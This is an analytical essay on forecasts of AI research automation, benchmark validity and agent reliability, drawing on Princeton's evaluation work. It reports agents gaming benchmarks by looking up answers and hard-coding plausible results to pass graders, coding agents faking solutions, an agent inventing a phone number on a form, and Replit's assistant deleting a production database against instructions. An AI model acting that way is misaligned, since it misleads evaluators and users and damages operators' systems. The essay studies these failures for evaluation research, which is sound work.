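Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that a system cannot game, and then finding the data to improve on it. Patel replied that good measures exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which developers already use to guide the first stage of training. Others are how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. A method that truly improves learning should improve results on many of these measures. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it also worked for images.

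Patel conceded more on data. A study he funded, by the Princeton student Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Patel argues that the objection still fails, because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other subject, so automated researchers could too. His answer is convincing for text from the internet but less so for fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect that some progress may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

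### Why the forecasters trust benchmarks and trends

Narayanan and the forecasters look at many of the same graphs. The forecasters rely on them because anyone can check a published score and a developer can give the same test to every new model. Anthropic's speed-up test is useful for this reason, even though the 52-fold figure means little by itself. Impressions from users and staff are harder to compare from one year to the next.

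Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that METR's time-horizon trend "has its flaws" but was the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that forecasting from it had "huge weaknesses." Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. The three therefore added two methods, which extrapolate trends in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

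The other reason for trusting trends is their record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they revised to about 75% by July. Although their scenario was too fast, most people underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd, who in March 2025 had extrapolated the trends to the end of 2026. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

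This is a problem for anyone who dismisses industry forecasts as hype, and it counts somewhat against the poor opinion of insiders' predictions that Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expressed in 2024. It matters less for the main dispute. Epoch AI notes that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but powerful AI to come late, because they doubt that the scores measure progress toward it. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Narayanan has similar doubts about benchmarks.

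### Why a bottleneck might not stop the loop

The forecasters agree with Narayanan that research has bottlenecks. Favaro and Clark report that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, and that staff now have more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. This is usually called Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole.

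Their first answer is that progress could still speed up enormously even if there is a limit to how fast it can go. If a tenth of the work could never go any faster, progress could become at most ten times as fast, but at that speed a year of progress would take only about five weeks.

They also expect the slow part to shrink. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Favaro and Clark suggest that organizations may get better at finding and removing bottlenecks in general. Chan and colleagues list possible ways around several other bottlenecks. For example, developers could improve an existing model repeatedly instead of waiting months for a new training run, or have models learn from their own attempts when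 human data runs out. In the discussion with Erdil, Kokotajlo said that current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need, would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had taken over the research.

Many of these workarounds depend on the acceleration they are meant to protect, because AI has to become good enough to remove the obstacles before they slow it down. Nobody has yet shown that it will. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models still get stuck wherever their judgment is weakest or they cannot check their own work. A researcher does not become 100 times more productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, summarized the opposing expectation that if AI becomes even slightly better than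 every human researcher, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and their number will outweigh every bottleneck.

Favaro and Clark's view of change outside the laboratory is much closer to Narayanan's. They write that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. They expect that bottlenecks would set the pace of change for most people even with full self-improvement.

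## Do benchmark scores show that AI can do a job?

Narayanan agrees with the forecasters that benchmarks are useful, but he said in Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that they "can't be the entire story of AI evaluation." He disputes that a high score shows a model can do the job the test resembles.

The basic objection is older than his work with Kapoor. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued that no finite set of tasks can stand for something as general as "language understanding." *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings. The Princeton group's main contribution has been to run many agents itself and examine the logs of their actions.

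### GPT-4's exam results

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it highlighted the model's scores on professional exams. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that some of these scores were too high because of contamination, meaning that the model's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. A model can then recall an answer without working it out.

Their best evidence came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. As they reported in AI Snake Oil, GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy problems from before September 5 of that year but none from after September 12. When they gave it only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

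These tests show that GPT-4 had memorized programming problems, but not that it had memorized exam questions. OpenAI seems to have used fresh questions for the bar exam. For most of the other exams it used public questions, and it checked for overlap by searching the training data for three random 50-character extracts from each question. That method misses questions with changed names and numbers.

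Their other argument would apply even to a new exam. A person usually needs good legal reasoning to pass the bar exam, and the same reasoning helps in practice. A model that has read a huge number of similar questions may pass with much shallower reasoning, then do badly when a client asks about a new technology or a recent court ruling. Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers should instead study how professionals use AI in their jobs.

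The bar exam result later looked weaker. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reported an MIT researcher's finding that GPT-4's "top 10%" score may have been relative to people who had already failed the exam at least once. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reported that GPT-4 also had particular trouble with the essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work.

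Models have become much better since then, and memorization no longer explains much of what they do. In 2026, for example, AI solved open mathematical problems whose solutions were not in any training data. These results also make it harder to argue that models rely on shallow reasoning. However, the exam is still no better as a test of legal work.

### Why a score can be too high

Benchmark designers need tasks with exact instructions and results that a program can grade, and much professional work has neither. *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (Reiter, 2025) cites a review of AI in law in which Kapoor and others found that the abilities that would matter most to lawyers are the hardest to measure.

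Even in programming, a computer can more easily check whether code passes a set of tests than whether anyone would want to maintain it. Kapoor and colleagues note in their work on open-world evaluations that maintainers do not accept most of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. The choice of tests still makes a large difference to the latest models' scores. On a coding benchmark hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, agents build up programs through a series of checkpoints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of the checkpoints. It passed all the tests, by Orlanski's measure, at only 32%.

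Many of the verifiable tasks developers use to train models now resemble benchmark tasks, and Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. A model can therefore improve much more on such tasks than on other work, even if the developer never sees a test question.

People who build agents can also tailor the scaffold to the test. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites such as Reddit. The top agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks. For example, STeP found a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. This suited the developers' purposes, but the score would have misled anyone choosing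 an agent for the real web. Benchmark makers can guard against this by keeping some tasks secret from developers. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues checked, only five had suitable unseen tasks or planned to add them.

Some agents get the answer without doing the task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks to build the group's public leaderboard, which they describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The trials cost about $40,000. They then used a language model to search some of the logs for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the grader. Eight cases are few compared with the 1,634 logs in the main analysis, so looking up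 answers probably contributed little to the scores.

A score can leave out how serious a failure was. An agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero on the task. The same logs recorded some agents booking flights with the wrong card, which an employer would mind far more than an unfinished booking.

The last problem is cost, because developers can raise accuracy by paying for repeated attempts. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost no problems on its first try, but over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues compared published agents with a simple method on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They called GPT-4 up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. This did about as well as the best of the published agents, one of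 which cost more than 50 times as much. Repeated attempts could therefore have produced the gains that researchers had credited to planning and reflection.

A company deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know the price. In the 2025 trials, two agents scored within two percentage points of each other on a web-browsing benchmark, but one cost $171 to run and the other cost $1,577.

### Why a score can be too low

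Agents also fail benchmark tasks for reasons that have little to do with their ability. A file may be missing, or a website may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. On three benchmarks in the 2025 trials, agents met at least one such obstacle in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. AssistantBench included an instruction not to guess, so Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even when it had found the right information.

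Budgets are another reason. A benchmark may contain hundreds of tasks, so researchers can't spend much on each. They couldn't give every task the roughly $20,000 that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent on one in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run.

Most agent benchmarks also test agents without human help. In one study that *AI Agents That Matter* cites, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Its score without help therefore greatly understated how useful it would have been to a worker.

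The Princeton group learned from its own test that a flaw in a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse than its score.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

In CORE-Bench, an agent reproduces a paper by getting its original code to run and answering questions about the results. *CORE-Bench* (2024) presented this as useful work because authors could check their papers before publication and journal editors could check submissions. The best agents at the time scored around 20%.

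In late 2025 the group used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to test Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest level. Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and pointed out mistakes in the grading. The group checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| In CORE-Agent, with the original grading | 42% |
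| In Claude Code, with the original grading | 78% |
| In Claude Code, with corrected grading | 95% |

The grading had a flaw that was hard to foresee. The group had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range estimated from those runs. For some papers, all three runs gave the same number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The group marked eight more answers as correct and dropped a task whose dataset was no longer online.

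The model was the same in all three rows, so the 42% badly understated AI's ability to reproduce papers. No single scaffold was best for every model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

The group declared the benchmark solved, but then found problems that could have made scores too high. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the logs and found errors in 15 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20. In some tasks, an agent could read the answer from a file of saved results without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

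Nadgir and colleagues corrected the tasks and added new ones. On the new version, one agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. The researchers also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had left out, such as physics and engineering, and the best agents scored 100% on these. It was reasonable to suspect the benchmark, but the best agents still succeeded after the researchers removed the shortcuts they found, which is good evidence that the ability was real.

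Reproducing papers in real life may still be harder, because the group left out any paper whose code took more than 45 minutes to run and asked for only some of each paper's results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also criticizes CORE-Bench for taking its papers from CodeOcean, a site for sharing runnable code, which favors projects that are already reproducible. In some fields, more than half of published results fail to reproduce even when the data and code are available.

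### Letting an agent publish an app

The group wants to supplement benchmarks with open-world evaluations, which are long tasks in real settings that would take a person days or weeks. Researchers run each task once or a few times, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and judge the agent mainly by reading its logs. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out the most an agent can do with enough money and help, because abilities that are rare and expensive now may soon be common.

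The first was the App Store trial, in which the researchers cared more about the paperwork than the programming. The agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms, submit the app and deal with the reviewers. It was Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, with a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The researchers told it about the evaluation and said they would count unnecessary requests for help. Preparation took about eight hours and cost $50, and they did two dry runs that stopped before submission.

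The agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The $25 is a better guide to what a second app would cost, since anyone could check less often.

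The agent made two errors. It lost track of the Apple login details it had been given and had to ask for help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Nobody noticed the invented number until the researchers studied the logs. People stepped in five times, but Kapoor and colleagues blamed the agent for only one of these interventions, which was over the lost login details. Three of the others were due to Apple's security rules or the need for human approval, and the fourth was due to a crash in OpenClaw.

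A pass-or-fail test would have missed the invented phone number, and it might have failed the agent for not passing a security check that Apple designed to block software. The finished app works, but its sound switch does nothing and the picture in its App Store listing has obvious formatting errors.

Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. The result is strong evidence for that concern, since a spammer can tolerate many failures, but much weaker evidence that an agent could replace an app developer. The app was very simple, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections for the agent to address.

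### What is wrong with small trials

A single success does not show how often the agent would succeed. A few runs cannot show which of two models is better, because the same agent may do well one day and badly the next. Another team may be unable to repeat the trial, since websites change and later agents may find descriptions of earlier attempts online.

The researchers also choose the task and decide when to help and which failures count. Kapoor and colleagues treated the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, and they acknowledge that this was a judgment call. OpenClaw was the agent's scaffold, so someone else could fairly have counted the crash against the agent.

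Help from people makes it even harder to say what the agent achieved. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a member of the CRUX team, and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and faked a solution when they worked without human help, but Claude Code succeeded when people guided it.

People can also disagree about what a success means. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which is impressive for agents working mostly by themselves. But users complained of basic faults that would have been unacceptable in a finished product. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement arose because the project never made clear whether it was testing how long agents could work productively or whether they could produce software people would want to use.

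They recommend stating in advance what a trial measures, recording every intervention and publishing the logs. Those steps let outsiders check the researchers' interpretation, but the number of runs is still small.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

The best reply to Narayanan is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in subjects that seem unrelated. This is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many tests into one number. If high scores came mainly from the peculiarities of each test, scores on different tests should not correlate so well.

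Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers two explanations for the correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks. Models may have some general ability that affects all their scores, as IQ is supposed to do in people. Or companies may collect training data for every major subject before each release, which would raise all the scores together without any general ability behind them. The second explanation is close to Narayanan's view that developers optimize for whatever they can test, but the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

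Epoch AI has some evidence that models have general ability. Models have improved at puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding large programs, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These results are evidence against the idea that models learn only what is on the test. However, the tasks have clear answers, and Epoch AI says it is less certain how far the improvement extends to work that is harder to check.

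Combining benchmarks also cannot remove a problem that most of them share. Individual grading mistakes should matter less in a large collection, but if every test leaves out work that a program can't grade, so will the index. Another difficulty is that many scores from outside sources were not produced with the same scaffold for each model, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes how Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale. On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 36 points.

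The link between scores and actual use is less well established. Epoch AI hopes that a point on its index might correspond to some amount of revenue, but it has not shown this. It has found in polls that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. The models may be capable of more, since Narayanan himself argues that people take a long time to change how they work.

Benchmarks can be valuable to researchers even if they are poor guides to whether AI can do a job. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about them, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they led to progress anyway. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, the researcher Greg Burnham says this may be a "golden age of benchmarking," because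 more capable models give researchers more to measure. But in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) says developers know much better how to raise a score than how to build a meaningful test for the best models.

### What would show that a score predicts performance at work

The most direct test would be to give several agents with different benchmark scores the same real work. If the score is a good predictor, the agents that did better on the benchmark should also do better on the job, by a margin large enough to matter to an employer. *AI Agents That Matter* suggested a similar test in 2024, with agents shopping on Amazon itself as well as on a shopping benchmark.

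To show that AI can do a job, a test would have to include the parts of the work that benchmarks usually leave out, such as unclear instructions and clients who change their minds, and experienced people would have to judge the results. The Remote Labor Index partly does this. It uses real projects from freelancing sites, and people compare the AI's work with a human freelancer's.

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether an agent that scores well on CORE-Bench saves people time. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 25 attempts with GPT-5.4 in Codex and 25 without AI, assigned at random, with a limit of three hours each. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. The real difference was probably larger, because five attempts without AI ran out of time and none with AI did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did all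 the work alone after a person started it.

The papers were not limited to ones already known to be reproducible, which partly answers the complaint about CodeOcean. But all five participants had co-written the study, and they could check the results only against the published papers. They also tested only one model. The experiment shows that an agent with a near-perfect score can save a lot of time, but not that a higher-scoring model would save more than a lower-scoring one.

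Benchmark designers could make such comparisons easier by explaining what they think a score means. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that they define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it and justify the claim that the test measures it. Researchers would then have to repeat these comparisons with new models, because a score that predicts performance at work today may stop doing so once developers train for the test.

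## Do more capable agents become more reliable?

Even if a benchmark covered the right work, its score would still be an average. An employer also needs to know whether an agent will succeed again on a task it has done once, and how bad its mistakes will be. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. But in tests of models from later in 2026, some repeated their successes far more often than earlier models did.

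The paper opens with agents that failed in public. In July 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to. New York City's chatbot for advising businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

### Two agents with the same score

In the ICML keynote, as published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan asked what it means for an agent to have 70% accuracy. It could mean either of two very different things:

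| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| When it succeeds | Always, on the same 70% of tasks | With probability 0.7 on every task |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Chance of five successes in a row on a random task | 70% | About 17% |

A company could give Agent A the tasks it always completes and leave the rest to people. Narayanan called an agent like B "pretty useless from a deployment perspective." He said none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined distinguished between the two.

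Outcome consistency measures the difference. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. The score compares the actual variance with this maximum:

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / (1/4) = (2p − 1)²

The group averages this over all tasks. For Agent B it is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16, and the chance of five straight successes is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

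According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in the February 2026 preprint mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Four readers pointed this out, and the group corrected it in the ICML 2026 version. The corrected score is slightly too high on average when there are only five runs, because five attempts often come out more lopsided than the true odds. Agent B, for example, would average about 0.33.

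### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency in how an agent works, comparing its actions, their order and their cost across runs. An agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards may complete every order, but an interruption between the two steps would leave the customer charged in some runs and not in others.

Robustness is how well an agent copes with changed conditions. The group measures it by dividing the agent's accuracy under those conditions by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. It does this separately for tool failures, changes in the format of data and tools, and reworded instructions with the same meaning.

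Predictability is whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. One measure is calibration. The group sorts tasks into bins by the agent's stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the actual success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in the bin and N is the total number of tasks. An agent that is 90% confident about every task but succeeds on 55% of them has a calibration of 0.65. But an agent with 70% accuracy could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70% confidence every time, which wouldn't show which tasks it got wrong. The group therefore also measures discrimination, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success received higher confidence. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

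Safety has a narrow meaning here. It combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The overall reliability score leaves safety out:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

It measures predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

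Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of customer-service tasks, yet its safety score was 0.96. Including safety would have raised its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90. Aviation engineers treat the frequency and severity of failures separately for the same reason, and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

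### How the group tested 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rabanser and colleagues ran them on two benchmarks. The 165 questions they used from GAIA require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a simulated airline, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

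Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The group turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words where the developer allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The software also injected faults into 20% of tool calls, changed names and date formats, and asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 when they finished. GPT-4o then checked the logs for rules the agents had broken.

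For the final version, the group also stopped agents from finding the GAIA answers. According to Princeton, agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, and some had gone straight to websites hosting copies of the benchmark.

### What improved and what didn't

Calibration clearly improved. Older models often assigned a high chance of success to tasks they failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, was closer to their actual success rate. Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. But on τ-bench, most agents were still severely overconfident.

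Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better, but on open-ended questions they are no better at identifying which answers are wrong. A company that wants an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person needs the agent to be able to identify them.

Safety also improved. The latest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

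Consistency improved least. Agents usually took similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and they often failed tasks they had already solved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task.

Agents handled technical faults and changed formats well, but some still did worse when a task was rephrased. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start the agent on a different search. Customer service tasks allow fewer valid actions, so a misreading does less damage.

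The good results on technical faults are weaker evidence than they look, because the test was much milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. With the stated probabilities, the agent would see only about 2% of calls fail.

### How large the gap is

In the keynote, Narayanan said reliability had improved by only "five or ten percentage points" while accuracy rose sharply. The group's published scores roughly agree. The Gemini figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and those for the older OpenAI model come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

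| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

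Comparing gains in points exaggerates how far reliability lagged behind accuracy, because reliability started higher and had less room to rise. A fairer measure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that each model closed. On τ-bench, the newer models cut the error rate by 37–53% and the shortfall in reliability by 26–50%, so reliability almost kept up. Reliability lagged mainly on GAIA's open-ended questions, where the newer models cut the error rate by 50–61% but the shortfall in reliability by only 18–38%.

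The scoring is open to criticism. The group designed its metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. This makes sense for comparing agents, but it has the odd result that an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If a better model succeeds half the time, the score falls to 0, and it returns to near 1 only when the model succeeds nearly every time.

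This pattern appears in the GAIA scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The least accurate agent, which got 13% of the answers right, and the most accurate, which got 79%, both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. Three agents that got about a third of the answers right had consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.65. Part of the flat trend in consistency may therefore come from early models that consistently failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 got 63% of the answers right and had a consistency of only 0.60.

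Predictability is distorted in the opposite direction. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so its predictability score can rise just because it gets more answers right. Predictability accounts for well over half of the rise in reliability from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, while consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.84.

Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. One of the benchmarks had only 26 tasks. The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark and did not test Claude Code or Codex, which many programmers use. The CORE-Bench results showed how much a different scaffold can change accuracy, and it could change reliability too.

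### Why Narayanan prefers collaboration to automation

Narayanan infers from these results that, for now, agents that work with a person will be much more successful than agents that run a process alone. A person who reviews the work can catch unpredictable errors before they do harm. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite being unreliable. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable if nobody checked its work.

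Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. When the airline refused to pay, a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's advice and ordered it to pay damages.

Consistency is a drawback in some collaborative work, such as when a writing assistant produces the same story every time. Narayanan therefore wants companies to design, and even train, collaborative agents and automation agents differently. He said companies currently tend to treat an automation agent as an ordinary agent that runs without a user.

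He also proposed a rule of thumb. For the time being, an agent can have only two of these three properties:

- It is general-purpose, meaning that people can instruct it to do many different tasks.
- It works where mistakes are costly.
- It runs without a person in control.

Traditional software can do high-stakes work on its own because its developers built it for one purpose. A general-purpose agent can do high-stakes work if a person remains in charge, or it can run alone where errors do little harm. Narayanan presented this as a limit of current agents and said he hopes reliability will keep improving.

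The measurements do not fully support the rule. The refunds in τ-bench were simulated, so an agent's mistakes lost nobody any money, and the paper sets no threshold for how reliable an agent must be to work alone. The three properties are also matters of degree. A company could let an agent handle an insurance claim but require a person to approve the payment, or it could restrict the agent to the types of claim on which it has never failed. Either arrangement would give up only a little automation or generality and might still save most of the labor.

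### Whether capability eventually brings reliability

A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, so at some point higher capability must make agents more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think current models are too far from that point for it to matter.

In *New Paper*, their post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped being a problem. At 99.9%, an agent that handled 10,000 refunds would get ten wrong. They do not think agents based on language models are on track to reach this range, but they list the possibility that they will get there among the ways they could be mistaken.

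They also point out that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They reject this forecast because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess based on experience in other fields of engineering, but their data do not test it. Their standard is higher than many employers could expect of people, whose accuracy on GAIA is typically just over 90%.

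The Princeton results stop at models released in May 2026. Since then, the strongest evidence against a persistent reliability gap has come from *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark in which agents attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, estimated each model's chance of succeeding on a random task 20 times in a row. The estimate was 12% for GPT-5.2, 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was only 12 points higher than GPT-5.2's, at 58% compared with 46%.

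An agent's chance of 20 straight successes can never be higher than its average success rate. GPT-5.2's chance was a quarter of its average rate, and GPT-6 Astra's was four fifths. So GPT-5.2 was much like Agent B in Narayanan's example, while GPT-6 Astra is closer to Agent A.

The same results support Narayanan's claim that accuracy and reliability are separate. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on repeated success. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 18%. The gap between capability and reliability has not closed for every model, and a buyer who looked only at average scores could choose a less dependable model.

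Another comparison more directly suggests that greater capability improves reliability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had a weaker AI model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, try to find the root causes of failures, with three runs per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher for Sol. But Sol succeeded in some runs and failed in others on just 7–8% of cases, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Sol's main advantage was greater reliability on cases Luna could already solve. This contrasts with the Princeton finding that smaller models are often just as consistent as larger ones.

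The best models are still far from dependable on harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote programming tasks in codebases unfamiliar to the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 27% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23%. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best combination of model and agent scaffold, which used Claude Opus 5, had a 79% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This result comes from only 17 tasks.

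Clearer instructions can also reduce the variation. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had agents work out the design of a circuit by experimenting on its pins. When the agents received guidance about the circuit's function, the average difference between Claude Opus 5.5's scores on two attempts fell from 16 points to 7, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 15 to 11. There were only 18 tasks, but the result suggests that some inconsistency comes from missing information.

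### Whether retries and checking can make up for unreliable agents

An inconsistent agent is "pretty useless" only if good results are hard to recognize. If companies can easily check results, they can have an agent try each task several times, and Agent B in Narayanan's example becomes the better choice. With three independent attempts at each task, Agent B would succeed at least once on 97% of tasks, while Agent A would still succeed on only 70%.

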